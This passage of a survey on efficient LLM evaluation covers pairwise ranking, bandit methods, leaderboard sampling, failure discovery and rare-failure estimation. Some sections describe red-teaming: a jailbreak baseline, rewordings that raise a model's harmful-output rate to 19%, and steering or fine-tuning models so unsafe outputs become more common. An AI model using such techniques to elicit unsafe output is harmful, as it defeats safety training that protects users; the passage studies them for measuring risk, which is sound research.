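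Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, adapt the idea to prompts that arrive one at a time. For each prompt, their Online LLM Picker must decide immediately whether to request a reference answer. It treats each model's answer in turn as correct and calculates how much the models' losses would vary. It is more likely to request the reference answer when the losses could vary more and when the best model is less certain. Importance weights correct for these unequal probabilities. If all the models give the same answer, the method skips the prompt.

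Across ten datasets and more than 130 models, some of them the same language model with different instructions, the method found the best model with up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best alternative. The reduction depended heavily on the dataset. When the goal was only to find a model within 2.5% of the best, the method needed 28% more labels than the best alternative on calculus problems and 20% more on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. On grammar correction it saved almost no labels, however close to the best the chosen model had to be. These labels were also reference answers, which software compared with the models' outputs.

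### The Bradley–Terry model

When people compare pairs of answers, an evaluator needs some way to turn the verdicts into a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each model a strength $w$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1, then A beats B 67% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. The model also predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. An evaluator can therefore rank many models without comparing every pair.

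The formula also implies that comparisons between evenly matched models are the most informative. If the gap between two models is measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their strengths, the information that one verdict gives about the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first model wins. A verdict between evenly matched models gives about 2.8 times as much information as one between models where the stronger wins 90% of the time.

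### Dueling bandits

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best but has to pay for every pull. In a dueling bandit problem, each pull compares two options. The algorithm picks two models based on the verdicts so far, a person says which one gave the better answer to a random prompt, and the algorithm updates its record.

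Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, tested 13 such algorithms on 13 datasets of stored human judgments. The datasets covered translation, summarization, paraphrasing, grammar correction and turning data into text, with 7 to 28 systems in each. They measured how many judgments each algorithm needed to correctly identify the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs.

The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer judgments on average than choosing pairs uniformly. RMED keeps a list of the systems that could still be the best and concentrates on comparisons that could rule them out. Uniform pairing uses most of its judgments on pairs that don't include the best system. With 28 systems, for example, only 27 of the 378 possible pairs include it. The reduction in judgments therefore grew with the number of systems, from 40% on one set of 14 translation systems to 97% on the 28 paraphrasing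 systems. The number of judgments RMED needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of systems, while for uniform pairing it rose with the square.

RMED still needed many judgments, from 864 to 24,132 depending on the dataset. Uniform pairing needed 825,211 for the paraphrasing systems. That dataset contains only 151,148 judgments, so the simulation must have reused them many times.

These figures also depend on Mohankumar and Khapra already knowing which system was best, so they could tell when an algorithm had settled on it. A company running the test for real wouldn't know this and would need a separate rule for when to stop. The method also assumes that one system beats each of the others more than half the time, and it doesn't rank the rest.

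Mohankumar and Khapra then replaced human judgments with an automated metric's whenever the metric's confidence seemed high, and used the metric to eliminate weak systems in advance. With a metric they had trained on human comparisons for each kind of task, this cut the remaining human judgments by an average of 89.5%. But the algorithm treats the metric's judgments as if they were human and, unlike prediction-powered inference, doesn't correct for bias. With less accurate metrics, it sometimes needed more human judgments than with no metric.

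All ten existing metrics tested on summaries predicted people's preferences worse than random guessing, so this part of the study left out summarization. One of the ten was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. SELECT-LLM's largest saving, 81.8%, was for summaries scored by ROUGE-L, so the model it picked there may not be the one people would prefer.

### Sorting models with noisy comparisons

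Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank all the models with ordinary sorting algorithms, such as merge sort. Merge sort splits the models in half, ranks each half the same way, and merges the two rankings by repeatedly comparing the best model left in each. Ranking eight models this way takes at most 17 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Ranking 46 models takes at most 213 instead of 1,035.

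Each comparison is a series of human judgments that ends when one of the two models' betting accounts reaches its threshold, unlike in ordinary sorting, where each comparison gives a definite answer. The method can also use an AI model to select the prompts, as it does when comparing just two models.

The tests used stored judgments of 46 models from LMArena, 19 from PPE and 17 from UltraFeedback, where an AI model rather than people supplied the preferences. The full method needed 7% to 22% of the stored judgments. It took about 9,100 judgments to rank the 46 LMArena models and 2,600 to rank the 19 PPE models. These counts are more useful than the percentages, which depend on how many judgments each dataset holds.

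The next table shows the results as the parts of the method are added one at a time, using merge sort. The figures for sorting alone are calculated upper limits. They assume that every pair has the same number of stored judgments and that the evaluator uses all of them for each pair it compares. The other figures come from the experiments.

| Method | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
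| All pairs, all judgments | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting alone (calculated) | 21% | 37% | 40% |
| Sorting and early stopping | 15.2% | 28.5% | 14.6% |
| The same, with varying error tolerances | 12.9% | 25.9% | 11.7% |
| The same, with prompt selection | 9.7% | 21.7% | 7.6% |

Sorting accounts for most of the reduction, and early stopping alone achieves much less. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave the same number of judgments to SERPANT, a method by Gu and colleagues that also uses betting accounts but spreads its judgments over all the pairs. SERPANT settled none of the LMArena pairs, 0.6% of the PPE pairs and 37% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

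On the two datasets with human judgments, prompt selection clearly helped only when combined with varying error tolerances. When every comparison had the same 5% tolerance, selecting prompts reduced merge sort's use of judgments from 15.2% to 14.4% on LMArena and from 28.5% to 28.1% on PPE. Both differences are within the noise of three runs. With quicksort, another sorting algorithm, prompt selection slightly increased the number of judgments on PPE. On UltraFeedback, it helped even with the constant tolerance, reducing merge sort's use of judgments from 14.6% to 12.2% and quicksort's from 14.5% to 11.5%.

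The varying tolerances allow a higher chance of error for pairs that are nearly tied or slow to separate. This is sensible because swapping two almost equal models does little damage to a ranking. But the method also accepts more errors overall. The tolerance could go as high as 99%, and at that level an account that starts at 1 only has to reach 1.01, which can happen after a single verdict. When the researchers gave every pair the same tolerance, equal to the average of the varying ones, merge sort used 11.1% of the judgments on LMArena and 22.3% on PPE. So on these two datasets, which have human judgments, most of the saving from this step came from accepting more errors overall rather than from choosing which pairs to accept them on. On UltraFeedback, the saving came from that choice.

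Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues scored each ranking by how often it agreed with the stored preferences. The looser tolerances lowered this score. On LMArena, a random order scores 50% and a Bradley–Terry ranking from all the data scores 62.6%. Merge sort with a 5% tolerance and random prompts scored 62.1%, and the full method scored 60.1%.

The 5% tolerance applies to each comparison, not to the whole ranking. If each of 213 comparisons has a 5% chance of error, about 11 will be wrong on average. To keep the chance of any error to 5%, each account would have to reach 4,260 instead of 20. Because a winning account grows exponentially, this would take about 2.8 times as many judgments per comparison.

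### When preferences don't form a single order

People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking of the three then contradicts at least one of these preferences. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many such cycles among the models in LMArena and PPE, but few in UltraFeedback.

Some of these cycles are probably noise. PPE has about 78 judgments per pair, and in a test of ten of its models, only 22 of the 45 pairs showed a statistically significant preference. The cycles also make little difference to how well a ranking can fit the data. Following the majority on each pair separately, without having to produce a ranking, would give 63.7% agreement on LMArena, only 1.1 points above the Bradley–Terry ranking. On the other two datasets, the difference was a point or less.

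Cycles make a ranking depend on which pairs people compare. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. If people compare A and B ten times as often as either other pair, it ranks A first, C second and B last, although nobody's preferences have changed. The order a sorting algorithm returns can also depend on which comparisons it requests.

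A ranking can also hide disagreement between groups of people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten equal groups, each with a different order, but everyone ranks f fourth. In both populations, for each pair, 60% of people prefer the model with the earlier letter, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking. Yet f is the favorite of 40% of the first population and of nobody in the second. More pairwise votes can't reveal this difference unless the evaluator also records who cast them.

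### How Arena pairs models

The site Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, has the best-known ranking based on human comparisons. Its 2024 design included a rule for actively choosing which pairs of models to compare. According to *ChatbotArena*, a summary of the paper that described the design, the chance of choosing a pair was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. This favors pairs with few votes or uncertain results.

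The site's later policies gave more priority to other goals. LMArena once gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes, and a weight of 1 after that. It gave the ten highest-ranked models a weight of 3 to improve visitors' experience. Arena's current policy, last updated in April 2026, typically gives publicly available models equal chances of selection, with some adjustments. Every battle (the site's term for a comparison) includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models.

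*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized the site's earlier practice. It found that closed models from large companies appeared in more battles than open ones, and estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, unequal sampling would make some ratings less precise but wouldn't favor any model. When the models' win rates form cycles, however, unequal sampling can change the ranking.

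Private testing can also distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and a company published only the highest score, that score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Arena still allows companies to test several versions privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but marks a tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release.

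## Finding failures and edge cases

Engineers can't tell what to fix from a failure rate or a ranking. Somebody has to find examples of each failure mode, which is a recurring kind of error with a common cause. The first example of a wrong refund deadline is valuable to the support company. A second and a third help the engineers work out when the error occurs. The tenth adds almost nothing, although it would count as much as the first in an estimate of the failure rate.

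### Rewarding variety

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, give an objective that rewards both new failure modes and supporting examples. If a search has found $K$ modes, with $n_k$ examples of mode $k$, its score is

$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(n_k,\,m),$$

where $m$ is the largest number of examples that count for any one mode. Suppose $m$ is 3. Thirty copies of the wrong refund deadline score 3. Twelve failures from five modes, with 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 examples, score 10.

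Under this objective, the value of a review is the chance that it reveals a failure whose mode still has fewer than $m$ examples. Reviewing an answer with a 90% chance of repeating a well-documented error is worth nothing, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of showing a new error is worth 0.1. Nobody can calculate these chances exactly, because the modes are unknown until somebody finds them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues use the objective only as a guide for designing their search. The objective also treats every mode as equally serious, so a company would probably want to give dangerous errors more weight.

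A search has to divide its reviews between topics where it has already found failures (exploiting) and topics it has barely looked at (exploring). Bandit algorithms often do this with an upper confidence bound, or UCB. Each topic gets the score

$$\hat p+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the topic's $n$ reviews that found a failure, $N$ is the number of reviews on all topics, and a larger $\beta$ means more exploring. The next review goes to the topic with the highest score.

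Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the company has found four failures in ten billing answers and none in two delivery answers. Billing scores 0.90 and delivery 1.11, so the company reviews delivery next. If two more delivery answers pass, delivery's score falls to 0.81 and billing's rises to 0.91, so the company returns to billing.

This rule counts failures without distinguishing between failure modes. If all four billing failures give the same wrong deadline, the rule still leads the company to collect more examples of that error. One remedy is to count finding a failure as a success only while its mode has fewer than $m$ examples.

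### Errors made with confidence

Searching for failures by a model's uncertainty misses its confident errors. For example, if the support assistant learned an outdated refund deadline, it may state the wrong date with complete confidence every time.

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged people to find a model's confident mistakes, which they called unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues pointed out in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) that this left the whole search to people. They proposed an algorithm that chooses which items people should check.

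One method takes the items on which the model is confident and groups them by similarity in features and confidence. A bandit algorithm then picks a group and draws a random item from it, and a person gives the correct label. The algorithm more often picks groups that have produced errors. Checked items leave their group, so a group that was full of errors can run out of them. The algorithm therefore gives old results less weight as the group shrinks.

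In one experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to rely on color, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search for such errors covered pictures that the classifier had labelled as cats with more than 65% confidence, and could check 20% of them. The experiment used the dataset's labels in place of a person's answers. The search algorithm soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It came closer to an ideal search than random selection, checking the least confident pictures, or checking those least like the training data.

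The researchers had created the color bias themselves, so the errors were bound to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method can beat a blind search only if errors occur in clumps and the features can tell those clumps apart. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) argues that when the features are inadequate, the learner needs new features rather than more labels. If the support assistant's wrong deadlines affect only customers in one country, and the company doesn't record the country, grouping questions by their wording won't expose the pattern.

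### Finding more examples of a known failure

Once people have found a few examples of a failure, a classifier can help them find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies active learning to error slices, which are groups of items where a model makes the same kind of mistake. The classifier predicts from each item's embedding whether the item belongs to the slice. A person labels the item the classifier is least certain about, the classifier trains on that label, and the cycle repeats.

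The classifier's uncertainty is useful here because an answer can lie near the classifier's boundary even when the support assistant being tested gave it with full confidence.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues tested this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, using stored labels instead of live reviewers. For comments with "disagree" reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of those available. Choosing the least certain comments worked better than choosing them at random or choosing a varied set. Classifiers for slices defined by a subject, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Classifiers for some slices defined by readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000, presumably because such comments share less vocabulary.

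These slices were subjects and reactions, and the researchers didn't check whether a language model made more mistakes on them. Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare failures, because a classifier that never predicts a failure can still score highly. The method starts from labelled examples of a slice, so it is better for finding more cases of a known failure than for discovering a new one.

### Sorting failures into kinds

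A team that has found hundreds of failures may not know how many kinds there are. Teams usually cluster the failures by their embeddings and have a language model describe each cluster. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that these clusters are often incoherent because embeddings mix many properties of each failure. Newer methods first label each failure with attributes, then group failures that share them.

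Similar failures can also have different causes. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups errors by which training examples influenced them, so that errors in a group are more likely to share a cause. This requires access to the training data, which few people outside the company that built the model would have.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested whether automated methods could recover known failure patterns. These were subjects or skills on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong, according to an answer key. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

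An AI model, o3-mini, scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored higher than IntegrAI, a clustering method, on five of seven combinations of model and dataset, tied on one and scored lower on one. Another clustering method had mixed results. A team whose failures fit into one prompt could reasonably try asking a model directly before clustering.

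### Searching with a tree of questions

Clustering can reveal only the kinds of error that are already in the collection. ProbeLLM, the method that Huang, Jiang and colleagues developed, writes new test questions instead:

1. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark. It stores every question it tries in a tree, along with the tested model's answer and whether that answer was right.
2. The UCB rule chooses between a broad and a local search, then picks an earlier question to build on.
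3. In a broad search, a language model sees examples of the topics covered so far and writes a question on a different one. In a local search, it changes details of the chosen question, such as names.
4. The language model works out the correct answer, with the help of web search and a programming tool. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with it.
5. When the budget runs out, software clusters the failures. Each embedding covers both the question and what was wrong with the answer, because embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group them by topic.
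6. A language model describes each cluster. It sees typical failures, plus borderline ones next to similar questions that the tested model got right.

One of the resulting descriptions concerns database design. The tested model correctly proposed a separate table for authors but also put each book's author in the books table, so the two tables could contradict each other.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search on five benchmarks and 12 models, limiting each search to 100 questions per benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, 71% to 90% of the questions produced errors. The rate was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier search method, and 35% to 46% for PAIR, a method designed for jailbreaks. The three methods also write their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree search.

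The clusters suggest that the high error rate doesn't just come from the local search producing many copies of one error. For four models, the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 to 19 clusters, compared with 2 to 6 for failures on the original benchmarks. But across five models, the clustering software left between 32% and 51% of failures unassigned to any cluster.

Five people checked samples of the results. They agreed with all the GPT-5.2 verdicts they checked and judged 94% of the reference answers correct. Wrong reference answers can account for a larger share of the apparent errors when the tested model is strong. When GPT-5.2 was itself tested, it was marked wrong on 29% of ProbeLLM's questions. If 6% of all the questions it was asked had wrong reference answers, they could account for about a fifth of its apparent errors.

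ProbeLLM has so far used only questions with definite right answers. A person could judge 100 open-ended answers, at two minutes each, in a little over three hours, so a budget of that size would suit human review. But a wrong or disputed verdict early in the search would also affect which questions came next.

### Using past results to guide the search

A search can start with better guesses if it learns from earlier evaluations. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a failure score $\mu(x)$ for each question $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the prediction. It learns from other models' results on the same questions or, if there are none, from results on questions with similar embeddings. The search picks the question with the highest value of

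$$\mathbb{1}\big[\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)\ge\lambda\big]\times\sigma^2(x).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the question could plausibly produce a failure score of at least $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. Among the questions where it equals 1, the rule picks the one with the least certain prediction.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. One question has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If $\beta$ is 0, only the first question qualifies. If $\beta$ is 1, both qualify, and the rule picks the second because its prediction is less certain. Each result also makes the predictions for similar questions more certain, which pushes the search toward different questions.

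ProEval can select existing questions this way, or give the selected questions to a language model as examples for writing harder ones. A third version also uses a bandit algorithm to choose a topic for each new question. The language model then transfers the difficulty to that topic, so a search that starts with problems about counting apples doesn't produce only more problems about apples.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 100 questions per run. The table shows the share of questions it failed and a variety score, which combines how evenly the failures cover different topics with how much their embeddings differ. The highest possible variety score is 0.75. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

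| How the search gets its questions | StrategyQA failures | StrategyQA variety | GSM8K failures | GSM8K variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing questions, guided | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New questions, guided examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
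| New questions, guided examples and topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Guided selection from existing questions found about three to four times as many failures as random selection, but the failures were slightly less varied. For new questions, guided examples led to many more failures than random ones, with little loss of variety. On StrategyQA, choosing topics as well found fewer failures than a language model with no guidance. A version with embeddings tuned on past results found slightly more failures there than no guidance, at 33.0%, but fell to 20.7% on GSM8K.

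The existing questions had answer keys, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the new questions and their reference answers. Four of the researchers solved 80 of the new questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the experiment would have recorded a pass. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than they reported. That is likely, but eight questions are too few to establish it, and on one of the eight Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer with faulty reasoning.

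### Having people confirm edge cases

Some outputs are edge cases because the instructions for judging them are unclear. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool that finds such cases for researchers who classify texts. The researcher supplies draft instructions and 500 to 1,000 texts. GPT-4.1 labels each text, reports its confidence, and proposes a rule for similar cases when its confidence is low. Software clusters the proposed rules into groups of 10 to 20. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, then writes a general description of each group and merges overlapping descriptions. The researcher decides which rules to add, and GPT-4.1 labels the texts again.

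Ten people, five of them coauthors of the paper, each tried the tool on their own data for about 45 minutes. Nine said it might help them discover edge cases they didn't know about, and six agreed that it clearly identified relevant ones. Four worried that it would miss some. Three participants checked 41 texts from the clusters and found that the descriptions fitted 33 of them. A check often took less than five seconds, far less than a full review.

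The study didn't compare the tool with reading a random sample for the same 45 minutes, although eight of the ten participants normally look for edge cases by reading part of their data. The worry about missed cases is also reasonable, because the tool relies on GPT-4.1's stated confidence. If the instructions are ambiguous about a text but GPT-4.1 reports high confidence, the tool won't list that text.

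### Prompts that fail only on later tries

A chatbot can still fail on a prompt that people have already checked, because it may give a different answer next time. If a prompt produces a bad answer 1% of the time, five answers will all be good 95% of the time. A sample of 150 would include at least one bad answer 78% of the time.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. They collected five answers per prompt from each model, then another 150 per prompt in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answers in the first run, 790 produced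 at least one in the longer run. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 such prompts did.

Giving every prompt 150 tries takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater used the five-answer results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail later. They based the predictions on each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text. Testing the 10% of these prompts ranked most likely to fail found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for random selection. For Qwen, a much simpler method that ranked prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed found 24%.

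The top 10% still meant about 74,000 answers for Qwen, so an automated grader, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. One of the researchers checked its verdicts on 200 answers and agreed with 80%. About a fifth of the answers it had called failures weren't failures in the researcher's view. Such mistakes matter more when each prompt is sampled repeatedly, because one false alarm is enough to make a prompt count as a failure. If a grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, about 14% of faultless prompts would have at least one answer flagged in 150 tries. People should read the flagged answers before engineers act on them, which takes far less time than reading all 150 answers to each prompt.

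### Testing whether a pattern is real

A language model can write a convincing description of almost any group of failures, even if they have nothing important in common. Searching through more groups also makes it more likely that one will have a high failure rate by chance. Suppose every kind of question has the same 7.6% failure rate, and the support company divides 500 reviewed answers into 50 groups of ten. There is an 83% chance that at least one group will have three or more failures. That group would seem to have a failure rate of at least 30%, and someone would probably label it as a distinct kind of failure.

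To find out whether a pattern is real, the company has to test it on answers that weren't used to find it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes this as the standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods, which find slices in one dataset and measure them in another.

Suppose the proposed pattern is that the assistant fails on questions that mention two products. The company could collect 40 new questions of this kind and 40 similar ones that mention only one, then have people judge the answers without knowing which group each came from. If 20 of the two-product answers fail and 6 of the others do, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence for the pattern. If 14 and 12 fail, both kinds of question are difficult and the number of products probably doesn't matter.

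The comparison group is essential because a variation on a failed question can also fail by chance. In their theoretical analysis, Huang, Jiang and colleagues treat one such failure as confirming a failure mode. But if the company tried 20 variations, each with only the ordinary 7.6% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 79%.

A coherent cluster of failures isn't enough to show that a model has a particular weakness, either. In another of ProbeLLM's human checks, people saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the clusters made sense to readers, but a law question would also stand out among four chemistry questions, whether or not the model was unusually bad at chemistry.

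Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth reporting. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit it divided by the number of right ones. For the support assistant, "hard questions" has a coverage of 79% but an error ratio of only 0.43, because 1,400 of the 2,000 answers that fit it are right. A narrower pattern that fits 60 answers, 45 of them wrong, covers only 6% of the errors but has a ratio of 3, and engineers can do much more with it. The right thresholds depend on how harmful the errors are, and the company should calculate both measures from new answers.

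### Mixing flagged and random answers

Every guided search relies on an assumption about where failures are likely, so it can keep missing failures that occur elsewhere. A team can reduce this risk by reserving part of its review queue for answers chosen uniformly at random.

Suppose the support company has software that flags 1,000 of its 10,000 answers, and 30% of the flagged answers fail. The company reviews 200 flagged answers and 100 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. It can expect to find about 60 failures among the flagged answers and 8 among the random ones, compared with 23 if it had drawn all 300 at random. About five of the eight will be failures the software didn't flag, and these are the most likely to reveal a new failure mode. When reviewers find one, the company can search for similar answers and update the software.

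The random part also shows whether the flags still work. If the failure rate among flagged answers fell to 8%, the software would be doing no better than random selection. Reviewers shouldn't know which answers are flagged, or they may judge them more harshly.

The company has to record why each answer was in the queue, so that it can estimate the failure rate from the 100 random answers alone. That estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 random answers. OpenAI's system cards similarly report results for hard prompts separately from those for simulated ordinary traffic.

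## Estimating how common a rare failure is

A targeted search can find many failures without showing how common they are. Suppose the company looked only where it expected failures and found 40 answers in which the support assistant revealed another customer's details. The fault could still affect one answer in 100 or one in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding a prompt that triggers bad behavior doesn't establish how often the model fails.

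The company can estimate a rate from such a list only if every answer had some chance of being reviewed and the company recorded those chances. A failure with a 1 in 2 chance of review represents two failures in the pool, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance represents 1,000. If 39 of the 40 failures had a 1 in 2 chance and the last had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the estimate is 1,078 failures, and the last answer accounts for 1,000 of them.

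Many searches can't supply these chances. A search that always takes the highest-scoring answers gives the others no chance of being selected. One that writes its own test questions, as ProbeLLM does, produces questions that customers may never ask.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does record them. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses it to estimate what share of each day's views went to content that breaks a policy. The chance of drawing item $j$ is proportional to

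$$C_j\,(s_j+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the item's number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from a safety model, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps every chance above zero. The estimate then divides by these chances.

Compared with sampling by views alone, using risk scores increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. The reduction in labels needed is probably smaller, because the sampled items have different weights. In a simulation, the sample contained nearly four times as many violations, but the confidence interval was 46% narrower, about the same improvement as collecting 3.4 times as many labels. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original scores.

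### What a clean sample can show

If reviewers find no failures in a random sample, the rate could still be well above zero. With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ random reviews are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but can't tell whether it is one in 200 or one in a million. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean reviews, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

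Social media companies face the same problem. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company reports only an upper limit, such as 0.04%, when a violation is too rare to measure precisely. With uniform sampling, a limit that low would require about 7,500 sampled views with no violations.

A filter that finds failures efficiently can make the upper limit worse. Suppose the support company's filter flags 1% of traffic. Reviewers check 150 flagged answers and find 15 failures, then check 150 unflagged answers and find none. The estimated failure rate is

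$$0.01\times\frac{15}{150}+0.99\times\frac{0}{150}=0.1\%.$$

But by the rule of three, up to 2% of unflagged answers could be failures. Since these make up 99% of traffic, the upper limit on the failure rate for all traffic is about 2%. If the company had instead reviewed 300 answers from all traffic and found no failures, the limit would be 1%.

The flagged reviews still give the engineers 15 examples and show that the overall failure rate is at least about 0.06%, which a random sample with no failures couldn't show. But they do little to lower the upper limit. With 30 flagged and 270 unflagged reviews, and the same failure rates, the limit would be about 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.2% would take about 3,000 unflagged reviews with no failures, however good the filter is.

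The most precise estimate also requires reviewing more unflagged answers than one would expect after finding no failures in the unflagged sample. If one unflagged answer in 2,000 fails, Neyman allocation assigns 88% of the reviews to unflagged answers. An equal split between flagged and unflagged answers is most precise only if about one unflagged answer in 110,000 fails.

### Making a failure more common, then correcting for it

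When a failure is too rare for people to find in a random sample, researchers can change the model so that it fails more often, then use importance weights to estimate the original model's failure rate. This method usually measures how often the model fails when it answers the same prompt many times. To estimate the failure rate in real traffic, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on a representative sample of prompts.

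For importance sampling over outputs, the altered model writes $k$ answers, and the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, and an altered model makes every failure 1,000 times as likely. In 500 answers, the altered model fails about 50 times. Each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. If the original model wrote 500 answers, it would have a 95% chance of producing no failures.

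Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models by changing their internal activations. They calculated the average difference between activations for safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the model's activations as it generated text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

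The method was tested on five safety-trained models with 313 harmful requests. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates near one in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one failure on average, so the comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures.

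Rewording a request can greatly change its failure rate. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A rate measured on one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate across traffic. Forecasts from a set of test prompts can also be wrong. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a method that extrapolates from the highest failure scores in a test set. The method typically predicts too many failures, but it can predict too few if the test set misses a rare failure mode.

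Importance sampling can also miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The estimate is then usually too low, but it is far too high in the rare run that includes such a failure. A surrogate's confident mistakes have the same effect.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training the altered model. Their method adjusts the original model's weights to make a failure more common, while limiting how far the model's probabilities move. They tested it on more than 300 rare events, with rates as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens and rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

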